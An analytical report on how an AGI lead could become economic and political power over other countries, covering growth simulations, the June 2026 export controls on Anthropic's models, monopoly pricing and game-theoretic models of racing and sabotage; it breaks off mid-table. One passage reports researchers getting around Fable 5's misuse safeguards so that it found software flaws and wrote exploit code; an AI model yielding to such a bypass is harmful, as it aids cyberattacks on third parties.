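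The ranges for *β* and *ρ* also favour divergence. At their midpoints of 0.5, *βρ* is 0.25, more than twice the highest threshold that the negative values of *λₓ* and *λ_z* can produce. Sytsma describes these effects as "entirely without empirical precedent", so there is no particular reason to centre the ranges on 0.5.

Sytsma did test several other choices. Counting fiftyfold gaps instead of hundredfold ones raises the share by about one percentage point, and lowering capital's share of income from 30% to 10% changes it by less than one. A much wider range for depreciation makes no material difference. In the illustrative cases, changing key values by 20% almost never changes the kind of outcome. None of these tests varies the range for *λₓ*, which affects the results far more.

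### Whether a follower could stop the divergence

Sytsma also simulated two ways for a follower to respond. Both begin once the leader's income is five times the follower's and continue to the end of the run.

Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder to build more capacity. In the medium version, *β* and *μ* fall by 20%, *τ* rises by 40%, *λₓ* falls by 0.04 and *λₕ* by 0.02. Ecosystem containment is meant to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for instance through technical standards and procurement rules. Its medium version lowers *β* by 10%, *ρ* by 20% and *λ_z* by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

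| Share of hundredfold gaps avoided | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, accumulation | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Denial, intelligence explosion | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Containment, accumulation | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |
| Containment, intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in over 90% of accumulation cases but only about 12% of intelligence explosions. In the explosions where it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years.

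The difference comes from the size of the policy changes. An accumulation loop depends on several links, and denial weakens most of them at once. In an explosion, *λₓ* has to become negative before the other changes can help much. Strong denial lowers it by only 0.06, so a *λₓ* of 0.3 falls to 0.24, and the technology gap would still double by itself in less than three years. A policy that cut *λₓ* by 0.3 would be far more effective. The simulations provide little evidence on whether export controls could achieve that, because Sytsma chose the size of the effect without estimating what real controls would do. The accumulation results also come from only about 80 runs.

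Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the explosion cases, in which strong denial prevented about 25% of hundredfold gaps if it started early, twice as many as when it started at a fivefold gap. It fits the accumulation cases less well, because strong denial was about equally effective across the earlier starting points, and when started at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial.

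A better reason for acting early is that holding the lead steady gets harder every year, whatever method the follower uses. With a *λₓ* of 0.3, a 10% technology lead grows by about 3% in the first year, so the follower can hold it steady by improving about 3 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would. To hold a fivefold lead steady, it would have to improve about 48 points a year faster.

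Sytsma's two packages only slow the leader down. A follower could also build more data centres or better models, which would enter the equations as a constant term that works against the leader. None of the simulations includes this term, so they don't show whether a coalition could catch up by investing. They also assume that the follower can restrict the leader, which requires controlling something the leader needs.

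### What the model leaves out

The assumption that AI can fully replace human labour does a lot of work. It removes the bottlenecks that lead most economists to expect slow growth, so more AI always means proportionally more effective labour. In an appendix, Sytsma replaces it with a formula in which AI and people are imperfect substitutes. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises effective labour by

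s = (ηa)^ε / (1 + (ηa)^ε)

per cent, where *ηa* is the amount of AI labour relative to human labour, *ε* is (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. When the two kinds of labour are equal in size, *s* is one half. If *σ* is above 1, *s* approaches 1 as AI takes over, and the economy behaves more and more like the one in the main model. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution changes the timing of a decisive advantage but does not rule one out.

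That conclusion depends on *σ* being above 1. At 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer for substitution between tasks, *s* falls towards zero as AI spreads. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, another 1% of AI would add only about 0.005%, and even a huge deployment gap would barely affect income. The appendix does not cover this case. It also contains only algebra and no new simulations, so it does not show how much the shares would change.

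The equations are linear and their parameters never change, so a growing gap has no upper limit. In reality, a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catch-up became faster as the gap widened, fewer combinations of parameters would make the gap grow without limit, and some leads would become very large but eventually stop growing. Parameters could also shift in the leader's favour, for instance if more capable AI learned more from each use.

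The model has no trade in goods and no third countries. If the leader sells AI services to the follower, both can get richer, and the follower may lose interest in developing its own. A third country might sell chips to one side and refuse them to the other. Two followers might pool their hardware, but the model can represent a coalition only if its members already act as a single economy. The model also can't represent Davidson's argument that a leader needs more than half of the world's output, because Sytsma measures gaps from a starting point of parity and not the size of each economy.

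Sytsma also assumes that AGI does what its operators intend. A leader that lost control of its systems, or had to pause deployment to make them safe, could lose its lead for reasons that the equations leave out. An accident could also seriously damage the follower.

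## How an economic lead becomes power over other countries

A country gains power over others when it can make them worse off and they have no easy way to avoid it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade gives a country power because it can cut that trade off, and that this power is greater when its partner would need more time and effort to find another supplier. A leader in AGI could therefore be enormously rich and still have little power over a country that could use a rival's model, or an open one, that was almost as good.

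### Withholding access

To hurt a country by withholding AI, the leader needs something the country cannot get elsewhere. It also has to distinguish foreign users from its own and accept the loss of their business. The harm depends on how much better the leader's model is than the best substitute. Since the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's cyberattack tests, a country cut off from Mythos 5 in June could have had an equivalent by November, at least for that kind of work. The same five-month wait would do far more harm if AI progress were much faster.

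The country would also need chips to run the substitute, and the leader may be able to withhold those too. A US rule from November restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five other countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

If a company refused to serve a country while two rivals kept selling there, it would mainly lose customers to them. A monopolist that refused would lose only revenue, perhaps temporarily, because the customers would have nowhere else to go. But a government can order all three competitors to stop serving the country. In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could give such an order to one of them.

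### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, 2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

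The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

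Both were new uses of the law. Until then, the department had applied its technology controls at most to a model's weights or code, not to the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had also advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely, without giving them the code, was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

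Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reason was the risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger seems to have been a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then found several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that he had declined.

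Froman (2026), in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions two other explanations for the order. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. The other is that the order continued an older quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions from the controls on Mythos 5. The exemption covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, so a Canadian could use the model while working for a listed American company, but Canadian companies had no access. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the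 government on future models and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 for the time being.

Allies had no more influence than anyone else. When the British government asked for an exception, the White House told it there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU, whose cybersecurity agency had been about to get access to Mythos 5, had to negotiate with the White House instead of Anthropic. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and two prominent French politicians called for more support for the French developer Mistral. The European Commission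 said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

The episode shows that the US government can cut off its closest allies within hours and that a leading developer will comply. It is much weaker evidence that withholding AI can coerce other countries. Washington did not publicly demand anything from London or Brussels, and the known concessions came from Anthropic. Nobody seems to have measured the economic cost, which was probably small because the shutdown lasted less than three weeks and customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best generally available model until a few days earlier.

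In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the episode a distraction, because Americans had lost Fable 5 too. Leicht worries more about American firms having plenty of frontier AI while other countries' firms have none. Leicht thinks security would be a poor justification for that disparity, since a model safe enough to sell to any American firm without a background check could hardly be too dangerous for British ones.

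Mythos 5 came closer to Leicht's scenario, because approved American institutions got it back before foreign ones did. But it was a specialised product for a short list of customers, so this is weak evidence of how a whole economy would cope without frontier AI.

Withholding access also hurt the United States. The order locked out some of the people who had built the models. It also undercut a government programme to sell complete American AI systems to allies, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out. Froman expects some countries to choose independence even if their alternatives are worse. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that Chinese models could already do most of what Fable 5 did, and notes that export controls cannot reach these models. A threat like this loses force each time a government uses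 it, if the targets have enough time to find alternatives.

### The developer and its government

A developer usually wants to sell to as many customers as possible, but its government may prefer to keep the technology at home. The government can license, block or seize what the developer sells.

Anthropic's dispute with the government began before the export controls. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). CEPA, a think tank, sees a pattern of the administration increasing the pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request.

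The government also put pressure on a company it had no such quarrel with. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners that the government had vetted, and said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the White House now decided which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied this, saying companies made these decisions themselves.

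Two of the three leading developers restricted their best models in the same month. Competition between them did not protect foreign customers, because all three are American.

The law may limit what the government can do. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory licensing scheme that had no basis in statute. Nobody has tested this. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued over the June order but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the customer's law firm, Spencer Fane. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear whether the framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026)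 in *The Many Open Questions*.

The leader has a financial reason to keep selling. Anthropic had just filed to list its shares when the June order arrived, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Leicht expects that developers with contracts and data centres abroad would lobby Washington for exceptions.

Developers have the strongest reason to keep selling abroad when several of them compete. If one of three stopped, its rivals would get the revenue and could spend it on more chips. A monopolist could stop selling without that risk. It might even prefer to, because chips that serve customers can't be used for its own research. Once AI research becomes valuable enough, it could gain more from using its best model itself than from renting it out. A government needs the revenue even less, since it can tax a whole economy.

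### Charging monopoly prices

A developer with no competitors can raise its price until it loses more from departing customers than it gains from the others. Suppose customers would buy no AI work at a price of $100 per unit, and each dollar off the price sells one more unit. Each unit costs $10 to supply. If *n* equal developers each decide how much computing capacity to offer, given what the others offer, the price is

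p = (100 + 10n) / (n + 1)

This is the standard Cournot model, which suits an industry where chips limit how much each firm can sell.

| | Price | Units sold | Developers' total profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $55 | 45 | $2,025 | $1,013 |
| Three developers | $32.50 | 67.5 | $1,519 | $2,278 |
| Price equal to cost | $10 | 90 | $0 | $4,050 |

With three developers instead of a monopoly, customers would gain more than twice as much, but the developers together would still make three-quarters of the monopolist's profit. If all three were in one country, most of that profit would go there. A price war could push the price down to cost, while an agreement among the three could restore the monopoly price.

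An open-weight model also limits what a monopolist can charge. If a task is worth $100 to a customer and an open model does it 70% as well for $10, the customer gains $60, so the monopolist can charge at most $40. Even a follower that never catches up can protect other countries from very high prices by publishing a decent model, as Chinese laboratories have done.

Prices for frontier AI models are currently falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the company charged for the previous version. Competition probably contributed, though cheaper computing could also explain the cut.

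A government could charge foreigners more even if competition between its companies kept prices down. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but in August 2025 the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. A similar condition on AI services would restore part of the monopoly price, with the money going to the state.

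### Buying foreign companies and factories

A leader could use its profits to buy productive assets abroad. This makes nobody poorer at first, because the sellers get paid, but the danger is that they sell too cheaply.

A factory worth $100 million might be worth $500 million if AGI ran it. If only one developer has AGI and refuses to rent it out, nobody else can make the factory worth more than $100 million. The developer can buy it for slightly more than that and keep nearly all the gain, unless the owner understands the situation and holds out for a share. If three developers have AGI, they bid against one another until the price approaches $500 million, and most of the gain goes to the owner.

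This route also takes a lot of money. Even if Anthropic could exchange its whole June valuation for factories and machines, it would get only about a quarter of 1% of the world's productive physical capital, which Davidson puts at $400 trillion. A leader would need many years of enormous profits, or a share price far above today's, to buy a controlling position in the industry of several large countries.

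Governments can block foreign takeovers, and many already screen them. They can also tax, regulate or confiscate foreign-owned factories on their territory. Owning factories abroad therefore gives the leader less power to coerce other countries than controlling an AI model that runs on servers at home. The exception is a factory that cannot run without the leader's AI, because it would sit idle if the host country confiscated it.

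### Drawing away profits and tax revenue

Most governments depend heavily on taxing wages. If a foreign developer's AI replaces local workers, their government loses the taxes on their wages, and part of what employers used to pay them goes abroad.

Suppose wages make up 60% of GDP and the government takes 30% of them in tax. If AI takes over a third of the work, workers lose wages worth 20% of GDP and the government loses revenue worth 6%. A monopolist that charges half of the old wages draws 10% of GDP out of the country every year. Local firms save the other 10%. If those savings become profit taxed at 25%, the government recovers 2.5% of GDP and has a revenue gap of 3.5%. If competition among three developers lowers the price to a tenth of the old wages, only 2% of GDP leaves the country and the gap shrinks to 1.5%.

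This example assumes that the workers find no other work. If they find other work, the country produces more than before and can recover some of the lost tax. The country would be in serious trouble if its firms paid monopoly prices while their former employees stayed out of work.

A government could tax the AI services themselves. This tax works best against a monopolist. With the demand in the table above, a monopolist would absorb half of a tax on each unit, whereas developers already selling at cost would pass all of it on to their customers. But a monopolist could threaten to leave, and its government could retaliate. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on digital services that fell mainly on American companies, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada had not lost access to any technology, but it gave way because it needed the American market.

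### When the leader no longer needs other countries' exports

Countries that import AI have to pay for it with something. If the leader's robots could make everything these countries now export, the countries might have nothing to offer in return. The usual answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Suppose a day of work in the leader's economy produces either 100 designs or 20 machine parts, while a day in the follower's produces either one design or two parts. The leader is better at both, but it gives up five designs to make each part, while the follower gives up only half a design. If they trade at two designs per part, the follower gets four designs for a day's work instead of one, and the leader gives up two designs for each part instead of five.

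The principle guarantees that trade can benefit both sides, but not that they share the gain fairly. A monopolist selling designs could push the price of a part down to little more than half a design, leaving the follower barely better off than without trade. If many sellers competed and the leader still made some of its own parts, a part would sell for close to five designs, and the follower would get almost ten designs for a day's work. With three developers, the price would probably be somewhere in between.

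The gain from trade also depends on a difference in relative costs. If the leader's robots improved until they made 200 parts a day, making a part would mean giving up half a design, as it does for the follower, and there would be no reason to trade. The follower could still make everything it made before it began trading, but a day's work that used to buy up to ten designs would now yield one. A country that had built its economy around exports would suffer severely. Competition among developers would not prevent this and might speed it up, because cheaper robots would replace foreign goods sooner, but competition would also let the follower buy the same robots.

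Relative costs are unlikely to match across countries for every product, so some trade would remain, but people might not earn enough from it to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. People could face the same problem if demand from AI raised the price of the land and energy they need. Countries that own land, energy or minerals would be in a better position, since the leader would want more of these as it grew.

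Losing export markets also makes a country easier to coerce. As long as the leader needs foreign chipmaking machines and materials, its suppliers can retaliate if it withholds its AI. Once it can make them itself, it loses little more than sales by withholding its AI. Replacing the suppliers would take years, even with very capable AI.

### Growing richer with a smaller share

A country can fall far behind the leader and still become richer. Suppose world output grows from 100 to 1,000 while one country's output grows from 4 to 5. Its share falls from 4% to 0.5%, but if its population stays the same, its people have 25% more to spend. If one developer had a monopoly, the country might not gain even that, because the developer would keep most of the benefit of its AI. With three competing developers, the country would probably do much better.

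This is a good answer to fears about what a shrinking share means for living standards, but it is less reassuring about power. If the leader's output rose from 25 to 900 in the same period, its economy would go from about six times the size of the smaller country's to 180 times. One per cent of the leader's output would then be worth almost twice everything the smaller country produced, so the leader could outbid that country for scarce minerals or energy, or subsidise a competitor to each of that country's remaining industries.

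## How states act when they expect a lead to decide

A government that expects lasting subordination if it comes second in developing AGI has reason to race, sabotage its rival or strike a bargain, even if that expectation is wrong.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. All participants faced the same scenario, so much of the disagreement came from their beliefs about AGI.

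So far, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden, decisive moment, according to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

### Racing or holding back

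*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on avoiding risks. The paper defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

The country that gets AGI first receives *A*. The other receives *B*, its gain from adopting the leader's technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse or conflict. A country's expected payoff is then:

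| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does.

For illustration, suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

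| | *c* = 10, rival holds back | *c* = 10, rival accelerates | *c* = 20, rival holds back | *c* = 20, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 34 | 60 | 24 |
| Accelerate | 66 | 50 | 56 | 40 |

When *c* is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 20, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each country prefers to do what its rival does. A country should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too, because the gain of 16 from accelerating is 80% of the cost. If *c* were 100, being 16% sure would be enough. Katzke and Futerman (2025) think that a race to superintelligence is a coordination game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma, because it would endanger the winner as well.

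A smaller prize has a similar effect. If *c* is 10 but the follower can buy or copy enough of the technology to raise *B* to 60, the gain from accelerating falls to 8 and restraint becomes stable. Open-weight models and competition among developers therefore weaken the incentive to race, as long as governments expect them to last. The June export controls gave other countries reason to doubt they would keep their access.

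Even a false belief that the prize is large can do damage. Suppose a six-month lead is worth only 2.5% of output, as it would be at 5% annual growth. Then *B* is about 97.5 when *A* is 100, and accelerating gains a country only 0.5. But if both governments think *B* is 20 and *c* is 10, they will race anyway, and each will lose 10 over a lead worth only 2.5.

Races are especially hard to stop in this model because it assumes that a single hasty country causes all the damage, so holding back prevents nothing once the rival has accelerated. If two hasty countries caused much more damage than one, a country might hold back even while its rival raced. In the example, the second country would hold back only if its own haste added more than 16 to the damage it suffered.

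### What repetition changes

Countries can change their pace as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose it repeatedly. In each round, AGI arrives with probability 1 − *p*. If it does not, the countries collect the interim returns from ordinary AI and choose again.

Suppose at first that each country picks one pace and keeps it. Holding back is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

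where *C* is a country's interim return when both hold back and *F* is its return when it accelerates alone. With *c* at 10, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, *C* has to exceed *F* by about 0.7. If the chance is 50%, *C* has to exceed *F* by 6. This is a demanding condition, because companies with better models usually earn more in the meantime, which makes *F* larger than *C*.

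Cooperation is much easier if the countries can punish each other. Under a "grim trigger", both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose a country's interim return is 3 when both hold back, 2 when both accelerate and 4 when it accelerates alone. Cooperation then fails without punishment, however distant AGI is, but with a grim trigger it lasts as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round stays below about 60%.

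The threat works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated. It also fails if both know which round will be the last. Neither country can punish the other after the last round, so both accelerate in that round. That makes restraint pointless in the round before, and so on back to the first. The model keeps *p* constant, but in reality AGI becomes more likely as AI improves, so an agreement that is stable today could break down as AGI gets close.

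### When sabotage is an option

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, reaches a more pessimistic result. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but both choose sabotage when the game is played only once.

Governments that care about their relative position can end up sabotaging each other, even though this slows growth in both countries. Suppose both economies would grow by 5%, and sabotage costs a country one percentage point of its own growth but takes three from its rival. A government that cared only about its own growth would not sabotage its rival, but one that values a point off its rival's growth at more than a third of a point of its own would. If both governments have that preference, both economies grow by 1%.

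In Root's analysis, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes both make the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition can help. The two results are compatible because repetition helps only if the threat of retaliation stays credible. If a country that loses one round enters the next one weaker, its rival has less to fear from retaliation and more reason to strike early. Root also finds that the risks of misuse and loss of control could create the conditions for cooperation if they build up for both sides.

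### Whether shared danger slows a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that shared danger does not help once a race is under way. Suppose AGI is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy and is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of its value and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, both lose *D*.

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

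Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. The country deploys as soon as *V* reaches

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

which does not depend on *D*. If *I* is 10, *π* is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, a country deploys once AGI is worth 12.5. But if a disaster would cost it 100, deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. In between, the country deploys at an expected loss because it would lose even more by following.

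A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it believes its rival's AGI has only a 0.7 probability of being safe, going first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10. This fully offsets the downside of deployment, so the country would deploy AGI almost regardless of its economic value.

Tan compares leading now with following now and leaves out the option of both countries waiting another year to make their systems safer. The result therefore applies to a country that is sure its rival will not wait. Abraham and colleagues describe an earlier stage, when both can still choose restraint. Sharing the prize slows the race in both models. In Tan's model, giving the follower a quarter of the value doubles the threshold to 25, and an equal split removes the reason to rush.

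### When one country is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence between a leading country and a follower, each of which can race or pause. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk but slows the country down. Even if both pause, one country still gets superintelligence first, so a pause here is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

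They measure the harm from a disaster relative to the benefit of a safe win. The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and a small advantage in capability matters a lot. The right-hand column is for a leader with an 88% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice.

| Stable outcome | Disaster cost, equal countries | Disaster cost, clear leader |
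|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Leader pauses, follower races | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

A clear leader has room to be careful, while a follower far behind has little chance of winning unless it takes fewer safety precautions. A smaller prize for winning also makes a pause easier to agree on. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the value of winning, equal countries could agree on a stable pause once the harm from a disaster reached 0.8, instead of 1.6.

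### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which would use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. A country that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable the project, for example by covertly disrupting training. Accelerating would then be less attractive, because the country probably could not gain the monopoly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, slows both sides down.

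The proposal requires each side to see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials for this reason. A government could also mistake a stockpile of chips for a superintelligence project when its rival is only expanding ordinary cloud services. More spying would help, but spies who can measure a laboratory's progress can often steal its methods too.

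It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence needs red lines that rivals can monitor and have communicated to each other. It also says that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the proposed red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor.

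Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line. They also think vague lines can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. But AI has been taking over AI research gradually, so an outside government would struggle to identify the month in which the work went from mostly to fully automated.

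Even a clear threat of sabotage might not deter a country from pursuing AGI. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow it down and reveal the country's intentions. If they are right, threats can delay a project, but a country that expected a large enough gain might still go ahead.

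The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and fears that both would be constantly ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it. Inspections probably would help, but without reliable ones, a public threat could push a government to act on bad information to protect its credibility.

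Sabotage is an even worse response to an economic lead than to a lead in AI capability. Factories and market shares grow over years, and no income gap marks the point at which a follower has lost. Even the self-reinforcing leads in Sytsma's simulations typically took about a decade to become overwhelming. A follower therefore has time to try investment or trade restrictions first. If its firms rent the leader's AI, an attack on the leader's data centres would also hurt those firms.

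Another approach is to make being second less dangerous. Mazarr recommends that countries keep up with the frontier, make their infrastructure harder to disrupt and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favours preparing for the transition over trying to win it. This approach raises *B* in the game above. It may also improve a country's chances later, since RAND finds it plausible that countries better at withstanding AI accidents could overtake the winner of the initial sprint.

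### What a third bloc changes

A coalition of middle powers would add a third player. Its members' markets and regulations can give them influence over how companies deploy AI, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. Some of them also make equipment that the leaders need.

A bloc could use this influence to penalise whichever leader accelerates, for instance by withholding chipmaking machines or restricting access to its market. In the first example, with *c* at 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone, so a penalty above 6 would make restraint stable. Stopping a race would take much more leverage than preventing one, because if the rival had already accelerated, the penalty would have to exceed 16 to make a country hold back.

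The bloc's threat would be credible only if the bloc were willing to punish both leaders and accept the harm to itself. It would lose sales, and a leader could retaliate by cutting off the bloc's access to its AI. The threat would also weaken as the leaders learned to make the equipment themselves.

If the bloc built its own frontier model, it could become another racer. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *c* at 20, a country in the two-player game needed to be 80% sure that its rival would hold back. If the bloc were as capable as the two leaders, and accelerating improved its odds by the same factor as theirs, a country would need to be about 90% sure that each of the other two would hold back. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional players to leave less room for a pause, and Tan expects shared danger to deter many players no better than two. A weaker bloc would be less likely to win,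 but it could still cause a disaster by cutting corners to catch up.

However, a third developer can also make winning less valuable. If it sold its model widely or published the weights, the winner could not charge as much and the others would depend on the winner less. Suppose this lowered *A* from 100 to 80 and raised *B* from 20 to 40. In the two leaders' original game, the gain from accelerating would fall from 16 to 8. With *c* at 10, the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. A bloc that developed AI carefully and shared it could therefore reduce the pressure to race, while one that rushed to win a monopoly would increase it.

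The bloc could instead side with one leader. Its chips, money and customers might turn an even contest into a lopsided one, which could improve or worsen safety depending on how bad a disaster would be. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if a disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good, equal countries can agree to pause, but a follower facing a clear leader races. If a disaster is five times as bad, equal countries pause only if they trust each other, while a clear leader and its follower both pause whether or not they do.

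The bloc could ask for a lot in return for its support, such as guaranteed access to the best models or a share of the profits. Its support would be most valuable while the leaders were close enough for it to decide which came first. But if a leader could get the machines it needed by offering one member a better deal, it would have good reason to avoid bargaining with the whole bloc.

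## What it would take for a coalition to build its own frontier model

A coalition of middle powers would have to catch up with developers that keep improving while it builds. Suppose it starts 18 months behind the leader and wants to catch up in 24 months. The leader makes another 24 months of progress in that time, so the coalition has to make 42 months of progress in 24 months, which is 1.75 times the leader's pace.

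In general, a project that starts *g* months behind and has *t* months to draw level needs an average pace of

r + g/t

where *r* is the leader's pace over the period, as a multiple of its pace at the start. If the leader doubles its pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has done since late 2025, the coalition has to move at 2.75 times the original pace. The table gives the pace that closes various gaps in 24 months.

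| Gap at the start | Leader keeps its pace | Leader doubles its pace |
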